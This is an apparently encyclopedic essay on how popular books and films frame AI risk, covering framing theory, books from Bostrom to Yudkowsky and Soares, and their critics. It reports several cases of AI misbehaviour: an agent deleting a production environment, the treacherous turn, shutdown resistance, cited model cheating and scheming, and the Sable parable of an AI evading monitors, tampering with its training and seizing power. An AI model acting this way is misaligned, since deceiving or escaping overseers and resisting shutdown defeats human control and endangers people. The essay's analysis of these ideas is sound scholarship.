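# How popular books, films, documentaries and podcasts frame AI risk, and what they do to public opinion

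## Frames, media effects and the kinds of AI risk

AI risk means harm that artificial intelligence (AI) does or might do, from unfairly refusing someone a loan to causing human extinction. Many people first encounter the idea in books, films, documentaries, series and podcasts made for a general audience. Such works are older than the technology, and the word "robot" itself comes from Karel Čapek's 1920 play about artificial workers who rise up against their makers.

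Writers, campaigners and researchers disagree about whether these works inform the public, frighten it or have little effect on it. The concepts used to study this question come mostly from research on news and election campaigns, so they need some adjustment to apply to a two-hour film or a 300-page book.

### What a frame is

*Framing* (Entman, 1993) gives the usual definition of a frame. To frame an issue is to pick out some aspects of it and make them prominent, to promote a particular view of what the problem is, what causes it, how to judge those involved and what to do about it. Entman's example was American news coverage of foreign affairs during the cold war. Reporters treated a civil war abroad as a problem, blamed it on communist rebels, condemned them as atheistic aggressors and offered American support for the other side as the remedy. A text need not contain all four parts,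 and many sentences contain none.

A writer could frame a recent incident involving one AI system at Amazon in at least three ways. In December 2025 engineers at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud computing business, let an AI coding agent called Kiro make changes to a system. An agent is a program that can take actions by itself on a user's behalf. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, which drew on Financial Times reporting, Kiro "determined" that it needed to delete and recreate the environment, and a 13-hour outage followed.

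| | Runaway mind | Careless company | Threat to jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | An AI acts on a plan of its own | A company lets an unready tool loose on its systems | Software takes over the work of engineers |
| Cause | The machine's autonomy | Hurried managers and loose access controls | Employers who want to cut labour costs |
| Judgement | Building such machines is reckless | The company was negligent | Workers pay for a gain that goes to owners |
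| Remedy | Limit or halt autonomous AI | Audits, legal liability, human sign-off | Retraining, union agreements, taxes on automation |

The verb "determined" suggests the runaway mind frame, because it implies that the program made a decision. Other details fit the careless company frame. Gizmodo reported that Amazon had pushed its engineers to use Kiro over outside tools. Fortune (2026) reported that internal documents had at first cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but that this reference disappeared before a meeting. In a statement of 20 February 2026, described by TechTarget, Amazon acknowledged a single outage, in one service in one of its 39 regions, and blamed user error. This third frame presents the problem as a wrongly set permission and the AI's involvement as a coincidence.

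Entman stresses that what a frame leaves out can matter as much as what it includes. The story about a runaway AI leaves out the managers. The outage hardly matters in the story about jobs, because a Kiro that worked perfectly would threaten engineers' jobs more.

Even people who work in AI disagree about whom to blame when it does harm. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. The most common answer was the data, though some blamed developers and others blamed the people who apply the technology. One interviewee recalled an ethics committee that broke up without agreeing on any standard, partly because its members could not find a way to treat the AI as a moral agent. The sample came from LinkedIn events and probably leans towards senior people, but ignorance of the technology is unlikely to explain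 the disagreement. The researchers identified three main disputes, one of which was whether an AI system is a tool or something like a mind. Humanlike wording may sway people on that question less than its critics fear, since *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reports only modest immediate effects on readers' opinions.

Some scholars think Entman's definition is too broad. In the strict sense, framing changes the wording of a message but not the facts. The classic demonstration is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the safer programme was described with the words "200 people will be saved", 72% chose it, but only 22% did when the words were "400 people will die". Most framing research uses the term more loosely. Scheufele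 and Tewksbury (2007), in *Framing, Agenda Setting, and Priming*, complain that a study comparing a message about financial risks with one about social consequences is comparing different content, and Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar argue that such a broad concept explains almost nothing.

The complaint applies to the three Kiro stories, each of which draws on different facts, and to nearly every popular work, since nobody makes two films with identical facts and different wording. Entman's wide definition is the only practical one for such material, but with it, when a documentary changes its viewers' opinions, a researcher usually cannot tell whether the presentation or the information caused the change.

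### The dangers that popular works describe

Loss of control is the AI danger most familiar from films. An AI system pursues a goal, people can no longer correct it or switch it off, and they are harmed as a result. The extreme case is existential risk from AI, the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or permanently and severely disempowers humanity. The system doesn't have to be conscious or hate anyone to cause such harm, though screenwriters tend to give it a motive.

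AI could cause mass unemployment without malfunctioning. Machines do the work more cheaply, employers buy them, and people lose their income and perhaps their sense of being useful. Biased or opaque decisions harm people in individual cases, such as when a program rejects mortgage applicants of one race more often than others, or when a facial recognition match leads police to arrest the wrong person. Often the victim cannot find out why the system made its decision.

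Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a human decision at the time. Such a weapon may do exactly what its commander wanted, in which case a government or an army is to blame, but popular works easily confuse this risk with loss of control. Financial instability covers two separate fears. One is that trading or lending programs that react alike could turn a fall in prices into a crash. The other is that investors could pour money into AI companies that fail to meet their hopes, causing a bust even if the AI itself does nothing wrong.

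People also disagree about whether to prioritize immediate harms or later dangers. *Immediate harms* are damage that AI does now or soon, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) describes one camp that warns of an apocalypse caused by artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and critics who reply that the most urgent risks are already here and are tied to power and inequality. A work that dwells on extinction therefore supports one side of this disagreement, whether or not its makers meant it to.

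Fiction draws on older fears. *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (Pintér, 2026), a Hungarian review of research on science fiction, describes four pairs of hopes and fears that Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal found in stories about AI. People hope to live forever but fear losing their identity; hope for a life without work but fear becoming superfluous; hope that machines will satisfy their desires but fear growing estranged from one another; and hope for dominance but fear an uprising. Unemployment and loss of control fit this scheme easily, unlike biased decisions and financial crashes, which came into popular works more from journalism than from myth.

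News coverage emphasizes different AI risks than films do. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to sort the harms reported by news outlets in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Its seven categories came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which merges 56 earlier lists. Of the American articles, 37.3% covered socioeconomic and environmental harm, 31.1% covered malicious use, and 20.0% covered the failures and limitations of AI systems, the category that includes loss of control. Neither autonomous weapons nor financial instability has its own category. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a related study of 27 countries, had a separate category for existential risk, which ranked fifth of six in news coverage, ahead only of environmental risk.

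Outlets in the six-country study also framed the same danger differently. When covering AI safety, left-leaning American outlets wrote about chatbots with crude, breakable guardrails, while right-leaning outlets wrote about the end of humankind. These contrasts are suggestive at most, because the researchers offer them as examples without counting them, and fewer than 500 of the 7,893 American articles came from the outlets rated furthest right.

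### How a work might change minds

Agenda-setting is the simplest of the proposed routes. It concerns *salience*, the importance people give an issue compared with other issues. Research on it grew rapidly after a 1972 study by Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw, and the core finding is a strong correlation between the issues the media emphasise and the issues the public thinks important. Scheufele and Tewksbury hold that agenda-setting affects whether people think about an issue, while framing affects how they think about it. A documentary could therefore raise the salience of AI and leave its viewers as divided as before on whether AI is good or bad. Scheufele and Tewksbury also suspect that exposure alone is enough for agenda-setting, whereas a frame works only on people who pay attention.

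A further step is priming, which Moy, Tewksbury and Rinke (2016) define in *Agenda-setting, priming, and framing* as the process by which a salient idea becomes the basis for judging something else. After a month of stories about automation, a voter may rate a president more on jobs lost to machines and less on inflation, even if their opinion of AI hasn't changed.

Framing works by connecting two ideas. If a book compares advanced AI to nuclear weapons and readers accept the comparison, whatever they already think about treaties and inspections starts to seem relevant to AI. But a reader who knows nothing about arms control gets little from the comparison unless the book explains it.

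Cultivation theory, which George Gerbner developed in the 1970s to explain television's influence, holds that a constant stream of similar messages gradually shapes what people believe about the world. Later researchers applied it to single genres, including science fiction. On this theory, thirty years of films about rebellious machines might affect beliefs a good deal, even though any one of them would hardly matter. The direction of the effect is not obvious, because a devoted viewer of science fiction sees many frightening machines but also spends hundreds of hours in worlds where advanced technology is normal and exciting.

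*Narrative transportation* is absorption in a story. People who are following a plot and worrying about its characters have less attention for arguing back, which is thought to make the story more persuasive than a lecture with the same message. Survey researchers measure transportation by asking viewers how mentally and emotionally immersed they felt. If the theory is right, the most absorbed viewers should change their minds most, and labeling the story as fiction should do little to reduce the effect.

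All of these describe effects on people who watch or read the work. A work can also affect opinion indirectly, by influencing a journalist or an official who then influences others. Montgomery College's textbook chapter *Agenda Setting Theory* describes the usual chain, in which the media's agenda influences the public's and the public's influences policymakers', though the public and policymakers can also influence the media. *The Stories We Govern By* similarly argues that shared visions of AI risk shape what institutions work on, what they fund and how they regulate. Entman's account of the debate before the 1991 Gulf War shows how strong the effect can be when elites agree. American leaders argued over whether to go to war immediately or try sanctions first, hardly anyone in power advocated negotiation, and journalists did not treat negotiation as news.

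For popular works about AI, the indirect route may well matter more, because one reader in a position of power can have more effect than a million cinema-goers. This route is also easy to miss, because if a film changes news coverage, people who never saw it absorb its ideas from the news. A comparison of viewers with non-viewers will then find little difference where the film had the most influence.

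### Why influence is hard to prove

*Self-selection* is the hardest problem, because audiences choose what they watch and viewers may have differed from non-viewers beforehand. Somebody already uneasy about AI is more likely to pick a documentary about its dangers, so a survey taken afterwards would show uneasy viewers even if the documentary had no effect. Paul Lazarsfeld and colleagues at Columbia University found a similar pattern in election campaigns in the 1940s, when people chose media that reinforced the views they already held. Researchers can adjust their figures for age, education and politics, but not for a curiosity or an anxiety that they never asked about.

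Timing also makes it hard to tell whether a book or film raised public concern about AI. OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022 and ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. If concern rose after a book or film came out in those months, the rise could also have come from people using these products or from news coverage of them.

Researchers also cannot rely on people to report what changed their minds. Each group in Kahneman and Tversky's experiment saw only one version of the question, so no participant could have reported that the wording had swayed them. A viewer who calls a film a turning point may be right, or may be naming the most vivid thing that comes to mind.

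The opposite mistake is to take the influence for granted. Pintér recounts how the British media scholar Jenny Kitzinger argues that scientists use science fiction as an alibi, attributing public worries to films and so avoiding discussion of those worries, although nobody has established how the films affect lay opinion or whether audiences accept what they see.

Research on public attitudes to AI relies far more on surveys than on media analysis. Of the 251 studies reviewed in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), nearly 60% relied on surveys, 12.4% used experiments within surveys, and only 3.2% analysed news media. Six kinds of evidence matter for assessing the influence of popular works, and they help answer different questions.

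- Analysis of the works themselves can establish which frames a book or film contains. It cannot establish that anyone accepted them.
- Case histories reconstruct from documents how one work led, or did not lead, to particular decisions. They can show that an official watched a film and then acted, but seldom that the official would otherwise have done nothing.
- Do people who watch a lot of science fiction think differently about AI from people who do not? Audience surveys can answer that, though self-selection leaves the cause open.
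- Controlled experiments assign people at random to see different material, which removes self-selection, so researchers can credit later differences to the material. Many use short extracts and ask their questions at once, and such results give little idea of what remains a year later.
- Before-and-after studies question the same people on both sides of an exposure and so measure change directly. Usually they have no comparison group, and anything else that happened in between could have caused the change.
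- Opinion trends show whether a whole population moved, and roughly when. They include people whom a work reached only through the news, which audience surveys tend to miss, but they cannot separate one work from everything else that happened that year.

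## What popular books about AI have argued

Between 2013 and 2019, before ChatGPT was released, six writers published popular books about the dangers of AI, but they disagreed about what the danger was. James Barrat, Nick Bostrom, Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell wrote about machines that pursue goals nobody intended. Martin Ford worried about jobs, and Cathy O'Neil worried about programs that grade people unfairly.

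### Machines with the wrong goals

Barrat, an American documentary filmmaker, opens *Our Final Invention* (2013) with a story about the Busy Child, a program that rewrites its own code to get better at learning and solving problems. Each round makes it 3% more intelligent, and the gains compound, so its intelligence doubles after 24 rounds and grows a thousandfold after 234. If a round took five minutes, the thousandfold increase would take less than a day. The program's makers get nervous and cut its internet connection, but by then it is far cleverer than they are and can probably persuade or trick one of them into letting it out.

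Barrat takes his explanation of why a program would try to escape from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to protect itself and acquire resources. A chess program, for example, can't win games if someone unplugs it. Barrat blames the companies and military agencies that compete to build such systems, often in secret. He is vaguer about remedies, proposing a public debate and safety guidelines like those biologists drew up in 1975 for experiments with recombined DNA. In the preface to a 2023 edition, he wrote that he was glad many researchers had joined him in warning people, but that he was still frightened.

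Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, begins *Superintelligence* (2014) with an unfinished fable. Some sparrows, tired of building nests, decide that an owl could help them build and watch for the cat. One of them, Scronkfinkle, asks whether they should learn to tame owls before they bring one home. The others reply that finding an owl's egg will be hard enough, and leave to look for one. Scronkfinkle and a few others stay behind to work on taming, without an owl to practise on.

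His owl is *superintelligence*, an intellect that vastly exceeds human intelligence in virtually all areas. The argument starts with how fast one could appear, for which Bostrom offers a simple formula:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort put into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard that is to do. While people do the work, effort grows slowly. Past a "crossover point", the system does most of the work of improving itself, so effort grows with its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant after that, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence, it cancels out the added effort, and intelligence grows at a steady rate.

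*Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) cites critics who attack different parts of this picture. Katja Grace, a researcher, found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it advance much faster, which casts doubt on the top of the fraction. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, suspected that research might hit a wall of growing complexity, which would raise the bottom of the fraction. The economist Robin Hanson objected that intelligence consists of many separate skills, so there is no single place to improve it and one project could not plausibly outrun the rest of the world.

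If one project did outrun the rest, Bostrom argues, its AI could impose its goals on the whole planet. His *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a machine as clever as Einstein could devote itself to counting blades of grass. His *instrumental convergence thesis*, which builds on Omohundro, holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to want the same means, such as survival and resources. Together, the two theses imply that a superintelligence could harm people without malice, by carrying out its instructions. Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong imagined that an AI told to keep people safe and happy would "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips". Testing may not reveal the problem, because a weak system with bad goals has good reason to behave well until it is strong enough to stop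 pretending, a shift Bostrom calls the treacherous turn.

Popular retellings tend to blur these claims. Quillette's *'Superintelligence,' Ten Years On* glosses "orthogonal" as "at variance with" human goals, which turns a claim about what is possible into a prediction of conflict. A sceptic can accept the orthogonality thesis as Bostrom stated it and still expect engineers to choose harmless goals. The essay also objects that nothing in executable code is equivalent to desire, but it concedes that Bostrom's machine needs no feelings. This concession somewhat weakens the objection, as do agents like Kiro, which now carry out tasks in many steps that they choose themselves.

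Bostrom blames no one in particular and compares humanity to small children playing with a bomb. He mostly recommends research into how to control a superintelligent system before anyone builds one. He also wants AI projects to cooperate, and favors slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. Brundage found little in the book about which technologies to slow or how to slow them. Bostrom hedges throughout. He gives human-level AI "a fairly sizeable chance" of arriving by mid-century, considers outcomes from extremely good to extinction, and expects to have made many mistakes. Newspaper columnists often missed this and tried to refute him by pointing out how limited AI was in 2015, although he had said that human-level AI could be decades away.

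Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, again treated people as a possible source of danger. The title of *Life 3.0* (2017) refers to life that can redesign both its body and its mind, whereas humans can redesign only their minds, by learning. The book opens with the Omega Team, a group inside a technology company that secretly builds an AI called Prometheus. The team first has it earn money by doing small online jobs, then uses it to make hit animated films, invent products through front companies, run trusted news channels and eventually take over the world. Prometheus does what its owners want for most of this story, so the danger is that a few people acquire enormous power.

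Tegmark also describes how Prometheus might break free. Much like Bostrom, he argues that an AI could harm people without hating them, just as the builder of a hydroelectric dam might drown an anthill in the valley without hating ants. Tegmark sketches a dozen possible futures, some pleasant, and asks readers which they would prefer. He worries most about drifting into a future that nobody chose. He wants more safety research, an agreement against autonomous weapons and a wide public conversation about which future to aim for.

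In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the best-known AI textbook, argues that his own field has defined success wrongly. In its "standard model", people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it as well as it can. People are bad at writing down everything they care about, and a flawed objective does more damage when the machine is more capable. Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. Even without a survival instinct, it will resist being switched off, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

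His remedy, the most technical of the six, is a machine that aims to satisfy human preferences but starts out uncertain what they are and learns about them from what people do. He shows with a small calculation why uncertainty helps. In his example, a robot is deciding whether to book a hotel for its owner, and estimates that the booking could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, with every value equally likely. If it books at once, the expected value is +10. If it asks first and lets her switch it off, there is a 40% chance that she does, which is worth 0, and a 60% chance that she approves a booking worth +30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = +18, so the robot does better by letting her switch it off. This advantage depends on her judging her own interests well, and it disappears if the robot becomes certain of what she wants.

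### Lost work and unjust scores

In *Rise of the Robots* (2015), Ford, a software entrepreneur, argues that machines are turning from tools into workers, and he describes an economic disaster that happens even though they work perfectly. American businesses used about 194 billion hours of labour in both 1998 and 2013, although their output grew by about 42% over that period. Earlier machines replaced muscle, and displaced farmhands found jobs in factories and then in offices. Ford expects machine-learning software to take over routine office work as well, including jobs that require a degree, so he thinks more education will no longer protect people. In his account, most people's incomes then fall, and because workers are also customers, companies eventually cannot sell what their machines make.

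Martin Ford illustrates his argument with an old anecdote from the car industry. Henry Ford II shows the union leader Walter Reuther around an automated factory and asks how he will get the robots to pay union dues. Reuther asks in reply how Henry Ford will get them to buy cars. In Martin Ford's account, each employer who automates makes a sensible decision, and the harm comes from all of them doing it. He therefore proposes changing how people receive income, through a guaranteed basic income of perhaps $10,000 a year for American adults. He discusses superintelligence in a late chapter but treats it as speculative.

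O'Neil, a mathematician who had worked at a hedge fund, wrote about much cruder software. The start of *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016) focuses on Sarah Wysocki, a teacher in Washington whose principal and pupils' parents praised her. In 2011 the school district dismissed her and more than 200 colleagues for low evaluation scores. Half of her score came from a formula that compared her pupils' test results with predictions based on their earlier results. Wysocki suspected that teachers at their previous schools had corrected the pupils' answers. If so, honest results in her class would have looked like a decline and lowered her score. Nobody could explain the calculation to her well enough for her to contest it.

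O'Neil uses her book's title, "weapons of math destruction", for models that are opaque, operate on a large scale and do damage. An institution wants to find something it can't measure, such as good teaching or trustworthiness, so it measures a stand-in. It then treats the score as fact and doesn't check whether the people it rejected would have done well. Sometimes the score causes the outcome it predicts. If employers refuse applicants with poor credit records, those applicants stay unemployed, miss payments and end up with worse records. The scores can also be close to random. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher, got 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next without changing how he taught.

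O'Neil holds the people who build and buy the models responsible, and observes that the rich are more often assessed by people and the poor by machines. She calls for outside audits, stronger laws on credit and discrimination, and an ethical oath for modellers, and she wants institutions to abandon some models.

| Book | Problem | Cause | Judgement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrat, *Our Final Invention* (2013) | An AI improves itself until nobody can control it | Drives for survival and resources, plus a secretive race | Developers gamble with everyone's lives | Public debate, shared safety guidelines |
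| Bostrom, *Superintelligence* (2014) | One AI gains power over the world and pursues a goal nobody wanted | Fast self-improvement, and the difficulty of specifying human values | Humanity is too immature for what it is building | Research on control first, and cooperation between projects |
| Ford, *Rise of the Robots* (2015) | Jobs disappear, and with them customers' incomes | Employers' ordinary incentive to cut costs | No one is to blame, but the economic rules no longer fit | Guaranteed basic income |
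| O'Neil, *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016) | Secret scores cost people jobs, loans and liberty | Poor stand-ins for what matters, and no check on errors | Institutions buy efficiency at the expense of the poor | Audits, stronger laws, an oath for modellers |
| Tegmark, *Life 3.0* (2017) | An AI, or the people who own it, takes over | Great competence in pursuit of goals other people don't share | Drifting into the future is irresponsible | Safety research, limits on weapons, a public choice of goals |
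| Russell, *Human Compatible* (2019) | Capable machines pursue badly specified objectives | The AI field's own definition of success | Researchers made a mistake that they can correct | Machines that stay uncertain about what people want |

The decade produced at least three rival accounts of AI risk, which focused on uncontrolled goals, lost work and unjust scoring. They differ on whether better technology would reduce the harm or increase it. A more accurate formula might have saved Wysocki's job, but more reliable software would worsen the job losses Ford warns about, and greater intelligence is what Bostrom fears. The remedies for one problem also do little for the others. For example, a basic income would not stop the Busy Child, and a robot built on Russell's principles could still put its owner out of work.

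Still, O'Neil and Russell describe nearly the same mistake. The Washington school district wanted good teaching but rewarded a rise in test scores. In Russell's terms, that is a badly specified objective, though teachers and administrators, rather than a machine, were optimizing for it. But readers of the two books learn to place blame differently. O'Neil teaches them to ask who bought the system and who is harmed by its errors, while Russell teaches them to ask how engineers should design it.

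### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 to build a superintelligence, but soon decided that building one would be extremely dangerous. In 2022 he announced, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity" (Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). In September 2025 he and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, nevertheless published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as an attempt to prevent that outcome.

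They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything remotely like current techniques and understanding, "everyone, everywhere on Earth will die". Much of the reasoning is familiar from *Superintelligence*: the AI ends up with goals that nobody chose, hides them while it is weak, and has no use for people once it is strong. Bostrom himself took from Yudkowsky the idea that a village idiot and Einstein are close together on the full scale of intelligence, and Collier's *More Was Possible* traces the core of the new book to posts that Yudkowsky wrote mostly between 2005 and 2008.

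Yudkowsky and Soares explain the unwanted goals by comparing AI training with evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who passed on their genes, but it produced a jumble of drives such as hunger, lust and a desire for status. Once contraception was available, people used it. They argue that, similarly, a company that trains an AI to follow commands will get a jumble of drives that led to obedience during training but may lead to other behaviour later.

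The book also uses stories about a chatbot to try to convince readers that any guess they make about an AI's eventual desires will be too tame. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes the chatbot, Mink, an AI whose makers trained it to keep users chatting. In the simplest version, which the authors call a toy example, a superintelligent Mink locks people in cages and makes them chat with delight all day. With one complication added, Mink prefers artificial chat partners, so it kills the humans. With a second, it spends eternity receiving strings of nonsense that trigger its sense of a good chat, much as opioids trigger a human's sense of reward.

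The longest story is about Sable, an AI that a company runs on all its chips at once to solve hard mathematical problems. During the run, Sable finds a way of thinking that its monitors don't recognise, and decides to escape. It influences its own training so that the weaker version the company sells to the public inherits its plan. Copies of that version then steal cryptocurrency, rent computers and recruit people who believe Sable is their boyfriend. Sable releases a mild virus that later causes cancers, and people desperate for cures give it enormous computing power to look for them. It uses that power to become superintelligent, and humanity dies.

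The main thing Yudkowsky and Soares leave out is Bostrom's hedging. Alexander says MIRI puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at around 95 to 99%. They also spend far less time than Bostrom on alternative routes to superintelligence and on schemes for controlling it. In *Resources for Introduction*, they explain that they put background and detail the argument didn't need into online supplements. They also say less about the benefits of superintelligence, which Bostrom described eloquently. According to a review in Arc, they would like a safe superintelligence one day but downplay their hopes of re-engineering humanity so that they can build a coalition to stop AI now.

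Their remedy is much more specific than Bostrom's. They want the leading countries to sign a treaty that halts progress towards superintelligence, bans research that would make powerful AI cheaper to train, and requires inspection of large collections of AI chips. They suggest that anyone could safely own up to eight of the best chips of 2024 without monitoring. Members would enforce the treaty against other countries, as a last resort by bombing data centres, even under threat of nuclear retaliation. The authors expect the halt to last for decades, and tentatively suggest using the time to make humans more intelligent so that they can solve the problem.

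On the book's website they published *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which doubles the chip limit to the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Together, those chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. The treaty would also ban any training run of more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations. By common estimates, GPT-3 in 2020 was below that limit and GPT-4 in 2023 exceeded it roughly twentyfold, so companies could no longer do training runs as large as GPT-4's. Developers would have to report runs above 10<sup>22</sup> operations in advance to a new international agency, which could pause them. The draft presents these numbers as guesses that experts would need to revise.

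### Objections and replies

Reviewers who already worried about superintelligence wrote some of the most detailed criticism. Collier, who counts herself among them, thinks the book's argument depends on a sudden leap from subhuman to superhuman AI. If progress is gradual, people can study each system and learn from their mistakes before the next one arrives. Yet the book covers the leap in two sentences in its introduction. Alexander makes a similar complaint about Sable, the book's fictional AI, which becomes much smarter overnight because its makers have a new technique. He sees the technique as a plot device that hides the real disagreement between MIRI and more moderate researchers.

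Yudkowsky replied to Collier that his argument does not require a fast leap. Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, gives the fullest defence of that position in *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He points out that Sable, the AI in the book's story, stalls at around human level for much of it. He writes that Sable's overnight jump was based on the performance of OpenAI's o3 model on a set of abstract puzzles, but he accepts that jumps of this size can add up to a fairly smooth curve.

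Bensinger's main argument is an analogy. Suppose a ruler gives a general one new soldier a day, and reasons that an army growing so slowly can never stage a coup. Eventually the army is large enough to stage one, and the general's loyalty up to then is little evidence of what he will do next. He thinks a gradual approach to superintelligence helps only in the way that driving off a 200-foot cliff is better than driving off a 2,000-foot one.

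This reply shifts the disagreement to a more useful question, which is how much researchers can learn about strong systems from weak ones. Collier says the authors believe that current AIs can teach researchers nothing, whereas Bensinger makes the weaker claim that current work is insufficient. But the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill, in a comment on Bensinger's post, asks how anyone can be confident that it is insufficient, given that researchers may have extra time and help from capable AIs. He puts the risk from AI at roughly 1 to 10%. Bensinger's analogy shows that gradual progress could end in disaster, but it doesn't support the book title's claim that disaster is nearly certain.

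Another dispute concerns how existing chatbots behave. Collier notes that ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users and that open hostility, like that of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, had become extremely rare. These systems learn from human writing, and their faults often have ordinary explanations. Flattery, for instance, keeps customers coming back. In her view, the authors cite facts about current AI when these help their case and fall back on theory alone when they don't.

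In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI would behave helpfully in normal conditions whether or not it was truly benevolent, so only its behaviour in unusual conditions can show the difference. As worrying examples, they cite Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which cheated on programming tasks and resumed cheating after apologising; an early version of Claude Opus 4, which schemed and tried to write self-spreading malware; and chatbots that have encouraged users' delusions, although they readily agree that doing so is harmful. They add that Anthropic judged the finished Opus 4 to be roughly in line with other models.

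That answer is logical, but it makes their theory hard to test, because good behaviour counts for very little against it while any strange behaviour counts in its favour. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a review by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), makes this complaint. A few critics have partly conceded as new evidence arrived. The reviewer in Changing Lanes' *Book Review* had argued that the book never shows that a capable AI must want anything. When reposting the piece, he cited an Anthropic experiment in which models graded transcripts. The models gave good grades about 74% of the time when told that a bad grade would lead to punishment for the transcript's author, but only 3% of the time when a good grade would lead to punishment. They apparently had a preference that overrode the task, though it was a rather kind one and very different from the alien desires of Mink.

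Many reviewers disliked the parables. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* calls the book's case "a daisy chain of thought experiments" when an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site, is more forgiving because nobody can produce direct evidence about a machine that doesn't exist yet. The parables may also address the wrong doubt. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* says most people are calmer than Yudkowsky because they don't really believe anyone will build a superintelligence, and that they have no firm view on whether it would be friendly. The book concentrates on the question of friendliness.

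Alexander thinks the treaty follows from the authors' assumptions and resembles existing nuclear arms control, but he found their plan for persuading governments to sign it thin. They want politicians to signal that they are open to a treaty, and everyone else to talk, protest and vote. MacAskill fears that the proposal could do harm by drawing people away from modest measures that would each reduce the risk a little, or by making them give up because a worldwide ban looks impossible. He describes talking to a potential donor, rich enough to double the charitable money going into AI safety, who refused to give because they thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI, which they believed would never happen. MacAskill guesses that the donor got this impression from an earlier article by Yudkowsky in Time.

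*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* argues that a treaty is realistic if world leaders come to believe the danger is real, and that past weapons treaties show how to verify compliance. Bensinger adds that calling a proposal politically hopeless helps to make it so. This reply is fair but incomplete, because it depends almost entirely on persuasion, and so on how much books can persuade.

### A sceptical alternative

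Adam Becker, a science writer trained in astrophysics, rejects the premise that a superintelligence is on its way. *More Everything Forever* (2025) discusses the future that technology billionaires say they are building, in which AI helps people overcome their bodies' limits and spread through space. According to Science News' *Tech billionaires' vision of an AI-dominated future is flawed — and dangerous*, Becker finds this vision implausible and morally fraught. He opens the book with Yudkowsky, whom he presents as a believer in the same future. Yudkowsky's ambitions for humanity include perfect health and immortality, according to Farrell (2025) in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*.

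Becker argues that the problem is the power of a few very rich men, that its cause is an ideology promising salvation through technology, and that the remedy is political, including much heavier taxes on great fortunes. In his view, people who warn of extinction add to the problem by treating the billionaires' fantasy as a serious forecast. Becker later reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for The Atlantic, in a piece that Karpf's *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete* calls scathing and cites as "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying". Yudkowsky and Becker both distrust the companies that build AI, but readers persuaded by Yudkowsky will fear that those companies are going to succeed, while readers persuaded by Becker will think that believing so only makes the companies more powerful.

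## What films, documentaries and podcasts have shown

Bostrom and Russell had whole chapters to explain how a machine could do harm without hating anyone, but a film-maker has about two hours and an audience that expects characters with feelings. Some films of the 2010s still came close to the published arguments, while others took little from them beyond the idea that AI is a threat.

### Four films from 2013 to 2015

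In Spike Jonze's *Her* (2013), a lonely man called Theodore buys an AI operating system that names itself Samantha. She wants to help him and to learn, and the two fall in love. But she learns much faster than he does. Eventually she admits that she is talking to thousands of other people at the same time and is in love with hundreds of them. She and the other operating systems upgrade themselves until they no longer need matter to think, then leave for somewhere she can't explain to him. Nobody is really to blame for the main harm, which is Theodore's heartbreak, and the company that sold him the software barely appears.

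No one in the story is malicious, but it depends on Samantha being conscious. If she felt nothing, the film would be about a man deceived by a product. Jonze also includes the runaway self-improvement that Barrat and Bostrom fear, but gives it a gentle outcome. By Omohundro's reasoning, Samantha and the other AIs should want more and more chips and electricity, which would put them in competition with people. The film removes that conflict with a single plot device that lets the AIs exist without matter.

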